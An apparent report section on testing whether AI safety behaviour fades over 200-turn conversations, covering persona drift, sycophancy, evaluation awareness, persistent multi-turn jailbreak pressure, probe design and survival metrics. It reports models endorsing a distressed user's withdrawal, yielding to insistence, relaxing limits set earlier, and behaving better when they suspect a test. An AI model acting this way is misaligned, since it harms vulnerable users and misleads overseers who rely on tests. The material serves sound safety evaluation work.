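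That experiment used assigned roles and only two turns, so it doesn't measure the danger of models drifting there naturally. The case studies are closer to ordinary use. In one, a simulated user grew attached to Llama and said they wanted to leave the world behind, and the model endorsed this instead of treating it as an emergency. Its position on the axis had slipped steadily over the conversation. When the researchers replayed the conversation and limited movement along the axis, the model responded better, which is evidence that the drift helped cause the failure. They didn't test frontier models or models trained to reason, and all the long conversations they measured had simulated users.

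### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency of a model to agree with the user when it shouldn't. Researchers usually trace it to training on human ratings, which can reward agreeable answers. A long conversation gives a user more chances to push the model to agree.

*Why LLMs Give In* (2026) found sycophantic medical answers in 2.0% to 3.1% of single-turn trials and 5.7% to 8.7% of multi-turn trials, depending on how many fake sources the user cited. Citing more fake sources increased sycophancy in single-turn trials but reduced it in multi-turn trials. The rate was highest when users kept talking without offering any evidence, so persistence may be more of a problem than persuasive argument.

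The same parts of a model appear to cause sycophantic agreement whether the user gives an opinion with the question or objects to a correct first answer. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) identified the attention heads that carry a user's opinion into the answer, and eight of the ten most influential heads were the same in both settings. This suggests that longer conversations trigger a weakness already present at turn 1, although the test included only one objection.

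Models also often keep seeking agreement once they have yielded to a user, according to SycEval, a benchmark cited in *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026). Simhi and colleagues got more mixed results for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Agreement carried over from one question to the next when the user suggested right answers, but hardly at all when the user suggested wrong ones.

Little of this evidence comes from very long conversations. *SPINE* (2026), which generates a new challenge after each reply, runs to 25 turns, while an earlier benchmark it describes uses five. Testers should also account for longer conversations giving a model more chances to lapse, even if it doesn't drift. If a model had a 1% chance of lapsing on each turn, regardless of what came before, 87% of 200-turn conversations would contain at least one lapse.

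### What happens when two models talk

Studies in which two models talk to each other show how much the other party can influence a conversation. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. When a model debated a copy of itself, the conversation started much like any other but ended in an attractor, a region of style and content characteristic of that model, whatever the topic. Attractors also appeared when the two copies had no sides to defend, so the debate format wasn't the cause.

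When two different models debated, each became more like the other, but to different degrees. Claude Haiku changed little but strongly influenced its partners, which picked up habits such as commenting on the conversation itself. GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced.

Ko and Geiping also describe a pattern that Anthropic reported and called "spiritual bliss". In more than 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4, the models went from discussing philosophy to thanking each other and finally to exchanging symbols. This may have happened because each copy replied with a slightly stronger version of what it had received.

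A human user won't usually echo a model that closely. But many safety tests use a model to play the user, and this simulated user can pull the conversation toward its own habits. The same chatbot might then seem to drift in different directions depending on which model plays the user.

An earlier study, *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents* (Choi, Hong and colleagues, 2024), had pairs of models discuss 36 personal themes and used questionnaires to track changes in personality and similar traits. Among nine models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, the larger ones drifted more. Giving a model a persona did not reliably reduce the drift. These models are now old, and later results don't show a consistent effect of size.

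### Drift in long coding sessions

Most of the studies so far stop at about 20 turns. *CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used 57 real work sessions, mostly programming, donated by 29 people. The sessions ranged from 28 to 2,484 user turns.

The researchers copied a session at some point, asked the model an unrelated question in the copy, such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?", and recorded the answer. They then discarded the copy so the question couldn't affect the rest of the session. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler text with the same length and structure. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it kept to the usual assistant manner, in which a model might say that it has no preferences.

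In one 1,242-turn session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.30 points lower after the real text than after the filler. The table shows six of the models. The drops are calculated from unrounded scores.

| Model | Score after filler | Score after coding session | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.63 | 1.98 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5 | 2.37 | 2.08 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.62 | 2.65 | −0.03 |
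| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | −0.05 |
| Command R7B | 2.35 | 2.50 | −0.15 |

Neither the developer nor the use of reasoning predicted which models would drift, and GPT-5-mini drifted more than the larger GPT-5. Llama had a small drop because it kept its assistant manner, but Opus 4.1 had one because it showed little of that manner even after the filler.

Because the filler was as long as the real text, length alone can't explain the drop. Shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated projects had a similar effect, so the cause appears to be the general kind of text rather than the history of a particular session. The 23 models were reading a transcript that Claude had written, so the result shows that they pick up a manner from another model's replies, which is not quite the same as drifting through their own.

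Across all 57 sessions, drift was already present at the first measurement, a tenth of the way through, and declined slightly after that. Most tests gave the models a limited stretch of text, which could have hidden a gradual increase, but tests with full histories showed the same pattern.

The sessions also included 169 compactions. On average, the size of the drift changed by only 0.03 points afterward, too little to count as a reset. In a maze task in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026), good or bad opening moves affected an agent's performance over the next 60 steps, even after the opening had dropped out of its context window. This suggests that drift persists through compaction because later moves can carry a pattern forward after its source has gone. Compaction could therefore make a model less safe, since it can delete an instruction, as Wang and colleagues'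 inbox test showed, while the habits that compete with that instruction may survive.

The size of the measured drift depends heavily on which model is the judge. Over the full set of sessions, the main judge's scores fell by an average of 0.165 points, but the scores from five judge models differed even in the direction of the change, and their combined estimate was close to zero. Their scores did match on which of the tested models drifted more. A September 2026 addition reports a large drop for Claude Opus 5 (1.20 points), almost none for GPT-6, and a drop between those two for Claude Fable 5.1.

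### Does drift level off?

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Drift No More?* that drift settles at a stable level rather than growing throughout a conversation.

The study measured drift as the divergence between two sets of probabilities for the next token, one from the model under test and one from GPT-4.1, which was assumed to keep to the goal. A divergence of zero means the two sets are identical. In one experiment, models had to keep rewriting a passage as three bullet points in an academic tone while the user asked for an increasingly casual style over eight turns. In the other, models played customers with a fixed goal, such as exchanging a keyboard, in simulated retail and airline conversations lasting about ten turns.

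In both, divergence moved up and down without a lasting rise. To describe this, the researchers fitted a line to the changes between turns:

change in divergence = a + b × current divergence

If b is negative, divergence tends to fall when it is high and rise when it is low. The expected change is zero when divergence equals −a/b, which is the estimated equilibrium. For Llama 3.1 8B in the rewriting task, a was 29.202 and b was −1.432, so the equilibrium was about 20.4. It was 14.8 for the 70B version and 1.8 for GPT-4.1 itself.

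The researchers read a negative b as evidence of a force that pulls the model back, but random noise would also produce one. If divergence varied at random around a fixed average, a lower value would normally follow an unusually high one, and b would be near −1. The three values without reminders were −0.96, −1.05 and −1.43. The data therefore show no runaway growth in divergence over eight turns, but they don't show that anything would hold the model in place for 200 turns.

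The setting was also favorable, because a customer with one goal keeps returning to it and so restates it. In the customer-service experiment, the drifting model played the user, not the assistant whose safeguards matter. Dongre and colleagues acknowledge that they tested few models and no safety-critical situations.

Even so, they are probably right that drift need not grow without limit. In the much longer coding sessions, drift appeared early and then eased slightly, which supports their view. So does the finding that position on the Assistant Axis mostly follows the latest message. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) examined 449 voice sessions in older adults' care and found that drift was usually rare at the start and most common in the later middle of a session. In sessions on physical wellness, it rose from 3% of replies in the first tenth to 38% about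 two-thirds of the way through. These sessions averaged only about ten replies, and other subjects showed much less drift.

A model can settle at a stable level that is still unsafe, such as mishandling one crisis message in ten. The level may also shift when the user changes the subject, because an equilibrium assumes a steady conversation. For example, someone might talk about recipes for 100 turns and then about despair for another 100.

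### Telling the causes apart

When a model lapses late in a test conversation, editing the history can show which explanation fits. The tester keeps the system prompt and final message the same, changes one thing in the text between them, and generates several new replies.

| Possible cause | Change to the history | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Dilution of attention | Replace it with neutral text of the same length | The lapse still happens |
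| Precedent | Replace only the model's earlier replies with neutral ones | The lapse becomes rarer |
| Change of character | Replace an emotional conversation with a practical one of the same length | The lapse becomes rarer |
| Agreement with the user | Remove the user's insistence but keep the subject | The lapse becomes rarer |

The causes overlap, so more than one change may help. An emotional conversation, for example, often contains both insistence and earlier concessions. A final message can look odd if the earlier conversation doesn't lead up to it, so testers should include some final messages that would make sense after any conversation.

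### When a change of persona is a safety failure

Much of the drift in these studies is a change of style. In the coding sessions, models became more willing to name a favorite language or say what they thought of the user, but their scores on direct questions such as "Are you a person?" hardly changed. Saying that it likes Python doesn't make a model less protective of users, unless its operator promised them that it wouldn't claim to have preferences.

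The change becomes a safety failure when the model stops doing something on the inventory of safety signals. For example, a character may say it is a licensed nurse, or the model may stop referring a suicidal user to a crisis line or bring up dieting again after the user asked it not to. Broken formatting is normally a nuisance, but it matters for safety if the format helps protect the user, such as an instruction to put an emergency number at the top of certain replies.

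Warmth needs particular care because models move furthest from the assistant character in emotional conversations. But a kinder tone at turn 150 may be what the user needs. *FIGS* (2026), a benchmark for sycophancy in longer conversations, scores unwarranted agreement separately from genuine empathy. In the case studies by Lu and colleagues, the harm came from what the models warmly supported. Qwen told a user whose family was worried about them, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind." Qwen could have been just as warm while taking the family's worry seriously.

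Companion apps complicate any measure of how far a model has moved from its usual assistant character, because their operators deliberately choose a different one. A model whose system prompt tells it to play a pirate is following its instructions if it still talks like one at turn 200. It should still say it is an AI when a user sincerely asks, and respond properly to a crisis.

Safeguards can also fail without any visible change in persona. A model may stay calm and professional for 200 turns and still leave out a warning it gave at turn 1. A persona score would not detect that, so testers need to test the safeguards directly.

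## Building a test that reaches turn two hundred

A direct test of the safeguards runs a conversation to turn 200 and checks along the way whether the model still does what the inventory requires. The team building the test has to decide who writes the user's side, how hard that user pushes, when to check, and what to compare the results with. Its budget then limits how many of these conversations it can run.

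### A long input is not a long conversation

Some safety benchmarks put all of their length into a single message. *LongSafety* (2025), for example, gives models texts averaging about 5,400 words, each with a request that raises a safety problem. Most of the 16 models tested gave safe answers less than 55% of the time.

A text of that size is about 7,000 tokens, roughly the length of 18 turns of 400 tokens each. But the model has written nothing before its answer, so it has no earlier concession to repeat, and no user has spent an hour disagreeing with it. A long-input test can therefore show whether a large amount of text weakens a safeguard, but not whether earlier concessions or accumulated pressure to agree would weaken it.

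Conversely, two hundred turns of 35 tokens each come to the same 7,000 tokens, and messages in companion-character chats can be that short. Testers should therefore record tokens and turns separately and, if possible, vary them independently, with some conversations containing a few turns and long pasted documents and others containing many short turns. A safeguard that fails only in the second kind is failing because of the back-and-forth itself, so a bigger context window won't help.

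### Who writes the user's side

The simplest source of user messages is a script that the tester writes in advance. Every model then receives the same messages, which makes comparison easy. But a script can't adapt to the model's replies. If the model asks a question at turn 12, the next message won't answer it, and by turn 50 the user's messages may no longer fit the model's replies. Scripts work best when the messages don't depend on the replies, as in a series of separate homework questions. They are also convenient for producing neutral text for the controls described below.

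A simulated user can answer whatever the model under test writes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (one model with two levels of safeguards) describes a typical arrangement. Policy experts specify the user's persona, aims and tactics, and another model, Claude Opus 4.6, writes the user's messages to match. The tests on covert influence campaigns use 16 scenarios, with ten different conversations for each.

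A simulated user can also drift away from its opening instructions. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), Salmani and Lewis told a model to play the user and keep pursuing a harmful request, and had a safety classifier label both its messages and the replies. The share of user messages labeled safe generally rose during the conversation, and after about turn 20 it was near or above 50% for much of the time. Without reading the messages, we can't tell whether the simulated user was losing its adversarial role or making the same request more indirectly, which a classifier could miss.

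One remedy is to brief the simulated user again at every turn. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools, gives its simulated user the objective, a summary of events so far and the latest reply each time it writes. Nobody seems to have tried this over 200 turns, but it should reduce drift, and a summary takes less compute to process than a full transcript. Testers should also check a sample of user messages from turns 50, 100 and 200 against the original specification. Repeating part of the test with a different model as the user is also worthwhile, because Ko and Geiping found that models pull each other toward their own habits.

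The specifications also need checking. Jia and colleagues used a model to generate most of their scenarios and had two people rate 160 of them for realism, correct labeling and suitable tools. About 96% of the ratings were acceptable on all three criteria. The most common faults were unclear roles or tasks and scenarios that didn't match the risk they were meant to test.

A prefilled conversation is an existing transcript given to a model as if it were the model's own history, so testing starts midway. Anthropic tested its late-2025 models this way, using real conversations in which users had described suicidal thoughts, self-harm or other mental health struggles. The users had shared them through the app's feedback button. The table compares the results with those of two other tests on the same subject. None of the three tests used a system prompt.

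| Model | Single message with clear risk | Multi-turn test | Prefilled real conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% | 91% |

The three models score within two points of each other on single messages but up to 30 points apart in the multi-turn test, so the single-message test alone doesn't show nearly all the difference between them. The columns use different cases, though, so the drop from one column to the next doesn't measure fading. Opus 4.5 even did better on the prefilled conversations, which Anthropic considers the harder test.

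The prefilled transcripts came from older Claude models that had sometimes responded badly. Anthropic points out that the test measures whether a newer model can recover from another model's mistakes, not how often it would get into the same position on its own. Conversely, a transcript in which the old model behaved well could make the new one look better than it is. People who press a feedback button also may not be typical users.

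Simulated and prefilled conversations gave very different results when used to test the same models for sycophancy. In an audit where one Claude model acted out scenarios over dozens of exchanges and another graded the transcripts, Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 scored 70% to 85% lower than Opus 4.1, where lower is better. But when Anthropic gave the three newer models older conversations that might contain sycophantic replies, Opus corrected course only 10% of the time, Sonnet 16.5% and Haiku 37%. Anthropic had not selected the conversations for bad replies, so some may have needed little correction. It attributes Haiku's better result to training that emphasized pushback, which testers sometimes found excessive. A team that ran only the audit would have had no reason to suspect that the models might have trouble recovering from earlier sycophancy.

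Human testers write the most natural messages, but they are slow, and they can't repeat a conversation exactly for a second model. Trajectory Labs, a firm that tested Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards, sent over 6,500 requests in roughly 74 hours, or about 88 an hour. One person working at that pace would need more than two hours for a 200-turn conversation, and an emotional conversation would probably take longer. Someone hired to play a lonely user is also acting, and may be bored with the part by turn 150. (Finding out what users themselves still understand takes a different kind of study, with participants who aren't playing a part.)

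A mixture of methods makes sense for most teams. Simulated users can supply most of the conversations, and prefilled transcripts can test late turns without generating the earlier ones. Teams can use a small number of human conversations to check whether the simulated ones are misleading.

### When the model suspects a test

A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would with a real user. Anthropic looks for this suspicion by examining signals inside its models during its automated audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or higher out of 10 for awareness of being tested, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

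A score of 6 means the signals connect the suspicion to something the model chose to do. Transcripts in which the model suspected a test but acted no differently score lower, so the 43% doesn't include them. The main complaint in cheema's post is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, the suspicion changed the model's behavior.

In a test of fading, a model's suspicion that it is being tested distorts the results less if it stays constant than if it changes. If the simulated user begins to repeat itself around turn 80, and the model recognizes the test and becomes more careful, its late replies will look safer than they would be in real use. The tester may then conclude that nothing has faded. Outside testers usually can't examine a commercial model's internal signals. They can search its written reasoning for remarks about tests, but this will catch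 only some cases. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 to be among its most capable models at controlling what appears in its reasoning, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

Testers can make test conversations look like the product's real ones, with similar message lengths, typing errors and changes of subject. To check the resemblance, they can ask a separate model to sort a mixture of real and test conversations. If it can tell them apart, the model under test probably can too. Testers can then compare its lapses in the more and less convincing test conversations. If it behaves worse in the more convincing ones, the overall result is probably too favorable.

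### Ordinary conversation and persistent pressure

A simulated user can chat as people normally do, or it can keep pursuing something the model should refuse. Ordinary conversation is the right test for most of the inventory, because those protections should last for users who never try to defeat them. Persistent pressure is better for testing signals that people have a reason to attack, such as refusals to give dangerous information. Some cases fall between the two, as when a person in distress keeps asking for reassurance that would harm them but isn't trying to get around a rule.

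Most of the published results come from tests that apply persistent pressure, so they probably exaggerate how fast safeguards fade for an ordinary user. Cisco's *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025) tested eight open-weight models with single-message attacks and with longer exchanges. The longer attacks succeeded 26% to 93% of the time, depending on the model, which was two to ten times as often as the single-message attacks.

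Salmani and Lewis ran much longer conversations than most studies do. They tested three open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 4 26B. Each conversation opened with one of two requests, either for specialized medical advice that should come from a professional or for dangerous information about building weapons. A second copy of the model under test played the persistent user, and the classifier Llama Guard 4 labeled each reply safe or unsafe.

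The study measures a conversation's depth by counting individual messages, starting with the opening request at depth 0. Replies fall at odd depths, so depth 11 is the sixth reply and depth 101 is the fifty-first. By this report's count of turns, the longest conversations reached turn 51, about a quarter of the way to turn 200.

To cover the early turns thoroughly, Salmani and Lewis had each side write two versions of every message, which produces 2,048 conversations by depth 11. They repeated this with ten random seeds. The branches soon become too numerous to follow, so for the longer test they let each conversation take a single path and ran 2,500 conversations for every model and request. The table shows the safe-response rate, the share of replies at a given turn that the judge labels safe.

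| Model and request | Turn 1 | Turn 6 (depth 11) | Turn 51 (depth 101) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma 4 26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma 4 26B, weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

All six rows fall between turns 1 and 6, and again between turns 6 and 51. Their average drops from 96% to 49%, then to just over 30%, so about 70% of the whole decline happens by turn 6. A ten-turn test under this kind of pressure would catch most of the decline, but its results would still look better than those at turn 51.

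All the conversations grew from two opening requests, so the evidence is narrower than their number suggests. The starting rates are also rough. In the branching test, each row has only 20 first replies, two from each of ten seeds, and a perfect 20 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate as low as 83%. That uncertainty is far too small to explain a fall to 44% or below.

A single automated judge labeled everything, and Salmani and Lewis acknowledge that another judge, or a person, might treat partial compliance or indirect guidance differently. The user was always a copy of the model under test, so changing the model changed both sides of the conversation. The rows therefore can't be used to rank the three models, and the researchers don't use them that way. They also didn't run ordinary conversations of the same length, so their result shows the effect of 51 turns of persistence but not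 how much of that effect would have occurred without the persistence.

Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 also tests for persistence, using simulated users who gradually steer the conversation toward harm. In the child-safety tests without a system prompt, the model responded safely to 99.9% of single harmful requests but behaved appropriately throughout only 84% (±6 points) of conversations. With the system prompt from Anthropic's consumer app, the figure for conversations rose to 100%. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that safety instructions in the system prompt had also improved Opus 5's handling of harmful requests, both in single messages and in conversations. An operator that supplies its own system prompt can't count on the consumer app's results, so it needs to test the model with the prompt it will release.

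Anthropic's policy experts also read the transcripts. They found that the model sometimes helped before it had established what the user intended, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. The second pattern is an example of fading. Each conversation gets only one score, so the scores can't show when the fading happened. The card's description of the method also doesn't include the number of turns in the conversations. Testers who want to plot survival curves need a label for every reply.

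Few studies change only the number of turns. Jia and colleagues did so with 180 scenarios and five models. In these scenarios, an agent handled a work task with simulated tools while the user pressed it to cut corners, for instance by updating a building permit before an inspection was complete. The researchers ran each scenario once with a limit of four turns and once with a limit of ten, keeping the model, system instructions, attacker settings and judging criteria the same.

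With the longer limit, the share of unsafe runs rose from 43.3% to 49.4% (p = 0.035). The counts and p-value together imply that 17 scenarios went from safe to unsafe and six went from unsafe to safe. Because scenarios changed in both directions, a tester who compared single runs of a handful of them could easily have found, by chance, that longer conversations were safer.

The increase was largest for what the study calls long-horizon instability, in which errors build up over many steps. Unsafe runs of this type rose from 22 out of 35 to 28 out of 35, and judging by the p-value, all six changes were for the worse. Objective drift, in which another goal gradually replaces the original one, stayed at 22 out of 35. The researchers deliberately included extra scenarios of both types. Weighting all 16 risk types equally would reduce the overall increase from about 6 points to about 5.

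The runs lasted at most ten turns, and some may have ended sooner. They also involved an agent with tools and an impatient user, which differs a good deal from an ordinary chat, so these percentages don't transfer to long chats. A team could still use the paired design to compare turn 20 with turn 200.

### Probes on side branches

A probe is a message, such as a sincere question about whether the character is human, that tests one safety signal. Testers should send each probe on a side branch, which is a copy of the conversation that they discard afterward. Ding and colleagues did this with their coding sessions.

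Without side branches, each probe would affect the response to the next. If the user mentioned suicidal thoughts in the main conversation at turn 10, the rest of the conversation would be about the crisis. By turn 50, the model could copy its earlier referral, so the test would no longer measure how it responds to a first mention.

Turns 1, 10, 50, 100 and 200 are reasonable points to probe in ordinary conversation. Under persistent pressure, testers should add a probe around turn 5, because much of the decline in Salmani and Lewis's study came before turn 6. In Jia and colleagues' main test, 93 of the 170 unsafe runs they examined (55%) first went wrong in the opening two turns. If the product uses compaction, testers should also probe the turns immediately before and after it.

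The probes come from the inventory. For the imagined companion app, they would include the question about being human, a request for a medicine dose, a first mention of suicidal intent, and a remark about food from a user who asked at turn 3 not to discuss dieting. The wording has to be the same at every point, because the effect of a change in wording could be mistaken for fading. Using several versions of each probe, all of them at all five points, is safer. A model's replies also vary from one attempt to the next, so each version needs several replies.

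Some failures take more than one message to appear, so a side branch can run for a few turns before the tester discards it. For example, a character may admit to being an AI, then claim two messages later that it went to school with the user's sister. Probes find only the problems that someone thought to look for, so the judge should also label the replies in the main conversation.

In a test of fading, testers should keep whatever reply each planned attempt produces, because retrying until something fails would make every late turn look unsafe. Anthropic's card describes another use of rewinding, in which an attacking model has up to 400 calls and, after a refusal, can return to an earlier point and try a new approach. That is a good way to search for a weakness.

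Many consumer apps don't let a tester copy a conversation. The tester can instead run separate groups of conversations, with one group ending in a probe at turn 10, another at turn 50, and so on. This takes more work and makes it harder to separate the effect of the turn from differences between conversations. If the app remembers users from one chat to the next, each conversation also needs a new account, because details of an earlier probe might otherwise carry over.

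### Controls that separate causes

Suppose the model gives a crisis referral less often at turn 200 than at turn 1. The conversation's length, its content and a lost instruction are all possible causes, and each needs a different fix. Four controls, all using the same probe and model version, help separate these causes.

| Control | How to run it | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh chat | Send the probe as the first message, with the usual system prompt | Whether the model had the behavior to begin with |
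| Neutral text | Send it after harmless, unrelated turns of equal number and length | How much length alone matters |
| Compaction | Replace the early turns with the summary the product would write | Whether summarizing makes the behavior less reliable |
| Restored signal | Insert the original disclosure or instruction again just before the probe | Whether a reminder brings the behavior back |

Suppose a model gives the referral in 96% of fresh chats, 92% after 200 neutral turns, and 75% after 200 turns of emotional conversation. Length then seems to account for 4 points of the loss and emotional content for the other 17. If compacting the emotional conversation lowers the rate to 60%, the summary accounts for a further 15-point drop. If restoring the instruction in the full conversation raises the rate from 75% to 90%, a reminder recovers 15 of the 21 points lost, and the team has good reason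 to try reminders in the product.

That arithmetic is right only if the effects of the causes add up, which they may not. *Is Length Really A Liability?* (2026) tested models on yes-or-no questions in conversations of different lengths. One model became less accurate as conversations grew longer, but only when they contained misleading material. It also became less likely to answer that it didn't know. DeepSeek more often said it didn't know when given misleading material, and it lost no accuracy. A control that used only neutral text would have missed the first model's drop in accuracy.

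To detect a combined effect of length and emotional content, testers need four histories: short and neutral, long and neutral, short and emotional, and long and emotional. If the safeguard fails only in the last, neither length nor emotional content is enough to cause the failure by itself. The short emotional history should contain the same kind of disclosures and demands as the long one, in fewer turns. Testers shouldn't just use the opening of the long one, because it may not be emotional yet.

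Poorly designed controls can also give misleading results. The neutral text must alternate between user messages and replies, because one long block would bring back the problem with long-input tests. It also shouldn't contain instructions that compete with the signal. When testers restore a signal in some copies of the conversation, they should insert an unrelated notice of the same length in others, to check whether the interruption alone changes the reply.

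For compaction, testers should run the product's own summarizer several times and note whether each summary kept the signal. Averaging the results over all the summaries can hide the cause of failures. In the inbox experiment by Wang and colleagues, for example, the agent broke the user's instruction far more often when the summary left it out.

### What two hundred turns cost

A chat model processes the whole conversation again for each reply, so doubling the number of turns roughly quadruples the total input. At 400 tokens a turn, the input grows from a few hundred tokens for the first reply to about 80,000 for the two hundredth. The average is about 40,000, so 200 replies take about 8 million input tokens. In general, the total is about half the tokens per turn multiplied by the square of the number of turns.

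Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

| Turns | Total input tokens | Input cost at $8 per million |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20,000 | $0.16 |
| 50 | 500,000 | $4 |
| 100 | 2 million | $16 |
| 200 | 8 million | $64 |

The replies add little to the cost. If they take up 300 of the 400 tokens in each turn, 200 replies cost $2.40, although a model that reasons before answering will write more. The simulated user adds more, roughly doubling the bill if it runs on a model with the same price and also reads the full transcript.

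Those figures assume no caching. With caching, the provider stores its processing of text the model has already read and charges less for reading it again. Only about 80,000 of the 8 million tokens are new text, so caching can save a lot of money. The saving usually depends on the earlier text staying the same, so controls that rewrite the start of the conversation will eliminate most of it.

Side branches cost much less than the main conversation. Sending one probe at all five points adds 361 turns of input, or about 144,000 tokens, which costs $1.16. Twenty conversations of 200 turns would cost $1,280 in input for the model under test, and ten probes in each would add only about $231. Once a team has paid for a long conversation, it makes sense to send many probes at each point.

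Adding probes to a conversation can't replace running more conversations, because all the replies on its branches share the same history. If the 6-point margin on Anthropic's 84% is a standard 95% interval, it implies about 140 independent conversations. Running that many at 200 turns each would cost around $9,000 in input before caching, not counting the simulated user. Prefilled conversations are a cheaper way to add variety, since a model can read a ready-made 200-turn history once for 64 cents.

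A team with less money can start by testing many kinds of conversation at 50 turns, for $4 each, and then extend the kinds in which safeguards weaken. It should also extend a few of the others, chosen at random, because otherwise it will miss safeguards that hold for 50 turns but fail at 150.

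## Turning long transcripts into measures of fading

A 200-turn test produces replies to the probes on the side branches and a safe or unsafe label for every reply in the main conversations. Testers need several measures to describe these results because a safeguard can weaken gradually, fail once and recover, or stay equally reliable throughout and still fail somewhere in a long chat.

| Measure | Question it answers |
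|---|---|
| Safe-response rate | How likely is a safe reply at this turn? |
| Retention | How much of the turn-1 rate is left at turn 200? |
| Hazard | How likely is a first failure at this turn, if there has been none so far? |
| Survival | What share of conversations have had no failure up to this turn? |
| Time to first failure | How long do conversations go before something goes wrong? |
| Recovery | After a failure, does the model go back to safe replies? |

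### Safe-response rate and retention

Retention is the safe-response rate at turn 200 divided by the rate at turn 1. A model that gives a crisis referral 90% of the time at turn 1 and 72% at turn 200 has a retention of 80%.

Retention can make a model that starts badly look good. *SafeMT* (Zhu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) used harmful requests to test 17 models that accept images, presenting the requests both as single messages and as dialogues of up to eight turns. Llama 3.2 90B responded safely to 89% of the single messages and 58% of the eight-turn dialogues, a retention of 65%. LLaVA-NeXT-7B was less safe on both, at 59% and 46%, but its retention was higher, at 78%. Testers should therefore report retention together with the two rates used to calculate it.

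### Hazard and survival

To calculate the hazard at turn t, testers divide the first failures at that turn by the number of conversations with no earlier failure. Survival, written S(t), is the running product of the chances of not failing:

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

Jamil and Schmitt (2026), in *TAF-MED*, provide data short enough to work through by hand. They wrote 500 scenarios in which a user described a serious illness, announced a plan to treat it without a doctor and asked about medicine. The user then asked for the same information in other ways in two fixed follow-up messages. Running the scenarios on each of eight models produced 4,000 conversations, and a judge model marked a reply unsafe if it gave guidance the user could act on. The hazard and survival figures below come from the published counts.

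| Turn | Unsafe replies | Safe-response rate | Conversations with no earlier failure | First failures | Hazard | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,054 | 74% | 4,000 | 1,054 | 26% | 74% |
| 2 | 2,521 | 37% | 2,946 | 1,585 | 54% | 34% |
| 3 | 2,122 | 47% | 1,361 | 225 | 17% | 28% |

Between turns 2 and 3, the safe-response rate rises because some conversations recover, but survival falls because another 225 fail for the first time. Survival can never go back up, since it counts only conversations that have not yet failed. Both figures treat partial disclosures as safe, and counting those as failures would lower the final survival from 28% to 21%.

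The conversations most likely to fail had already failed before turn 3, so the drop in hazard there doesn't show that the models had become more careful. Suppose half of all conversations have a constant hazard of 2% per turn and the other half 0.1%. The combined hazard would fall from 1.05% at turn 1 to about 0.35% at turn 100, although no conversation had become safer. Hazard is better plotted separately for each model and type of conversation.

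### A small constant risk

Retention doesn't measure the risk that accumulates over a conversation when a model doesn't fade. If the model has a constant 0.5% chance of failing on each turn, its safe-response rate is 99.5% at both turn 1 and turn 200, so retention is 100%. But survival, the chance of reaching a given turn without any failure, is 0.995^200 at turn 200, or about 37%. At turn 10 it is still 95%, so a short test would show little of the problem.

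*TRACE* (2026) notes that the chance of at least one failure can't exceed the sum of the chances of failure at each turn. For ten turns at 0.5% each, this limit is 5%, close to the exact 4.9%. For 200 turns it is 100%, which rules nothing out, so testers should instead multiply together the chances of getting through each turn without a failure and subtract the result from 1.

Low survival at turn 200 therefore doesn't prove fading. To show fading, testers need a hazard that rises or a safe-response rate that falls on identical probes as the conversation gets longer. The probes are better evidence because hazard also depends on what users bring up. A model that mishandles every crisis will still have a low hazard if users rarely mention a crisis.

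### Time to first failure

The median time to first failure is the first turn at which survival is 50% or lower. With a constant hazard of 0.5%, that is turn 139. If more than half of the conversations never fail, there is no median to report. Testers can instead report the restricted mean survival time, which is the average number of turns before the first failure, counting at most 200 turns per conversation. They calculate it by adding up the survival figures from turn 1 to turn 200, which gives 126 in this example.

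In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) applied this measure to 84,540 runs of a task in which a model could take a small reward at once or wait 20 steps for a larger one. In more than four-fifths of the runs, the model never took the small reward. The team also estimated hazard with logistic regression, in which the log-odds of failing are the sum of one term for the step and others for the experimental conditions. A safety tester could use the same method to estimate how much an emotional conversation raises the hazard at a given turn.

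The task was unrelated to safety, but the models' stated reasons for giving in changed over time, and safety testers might look for a similar change. Impulse or craving was the stated reason for 43% of failures in the first six steps and 16% in the last six, when fatigue or boredom accounted for 20%. Late failures may need a different fix from early ones, so the two groups are worth reading separately.

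### Recovery

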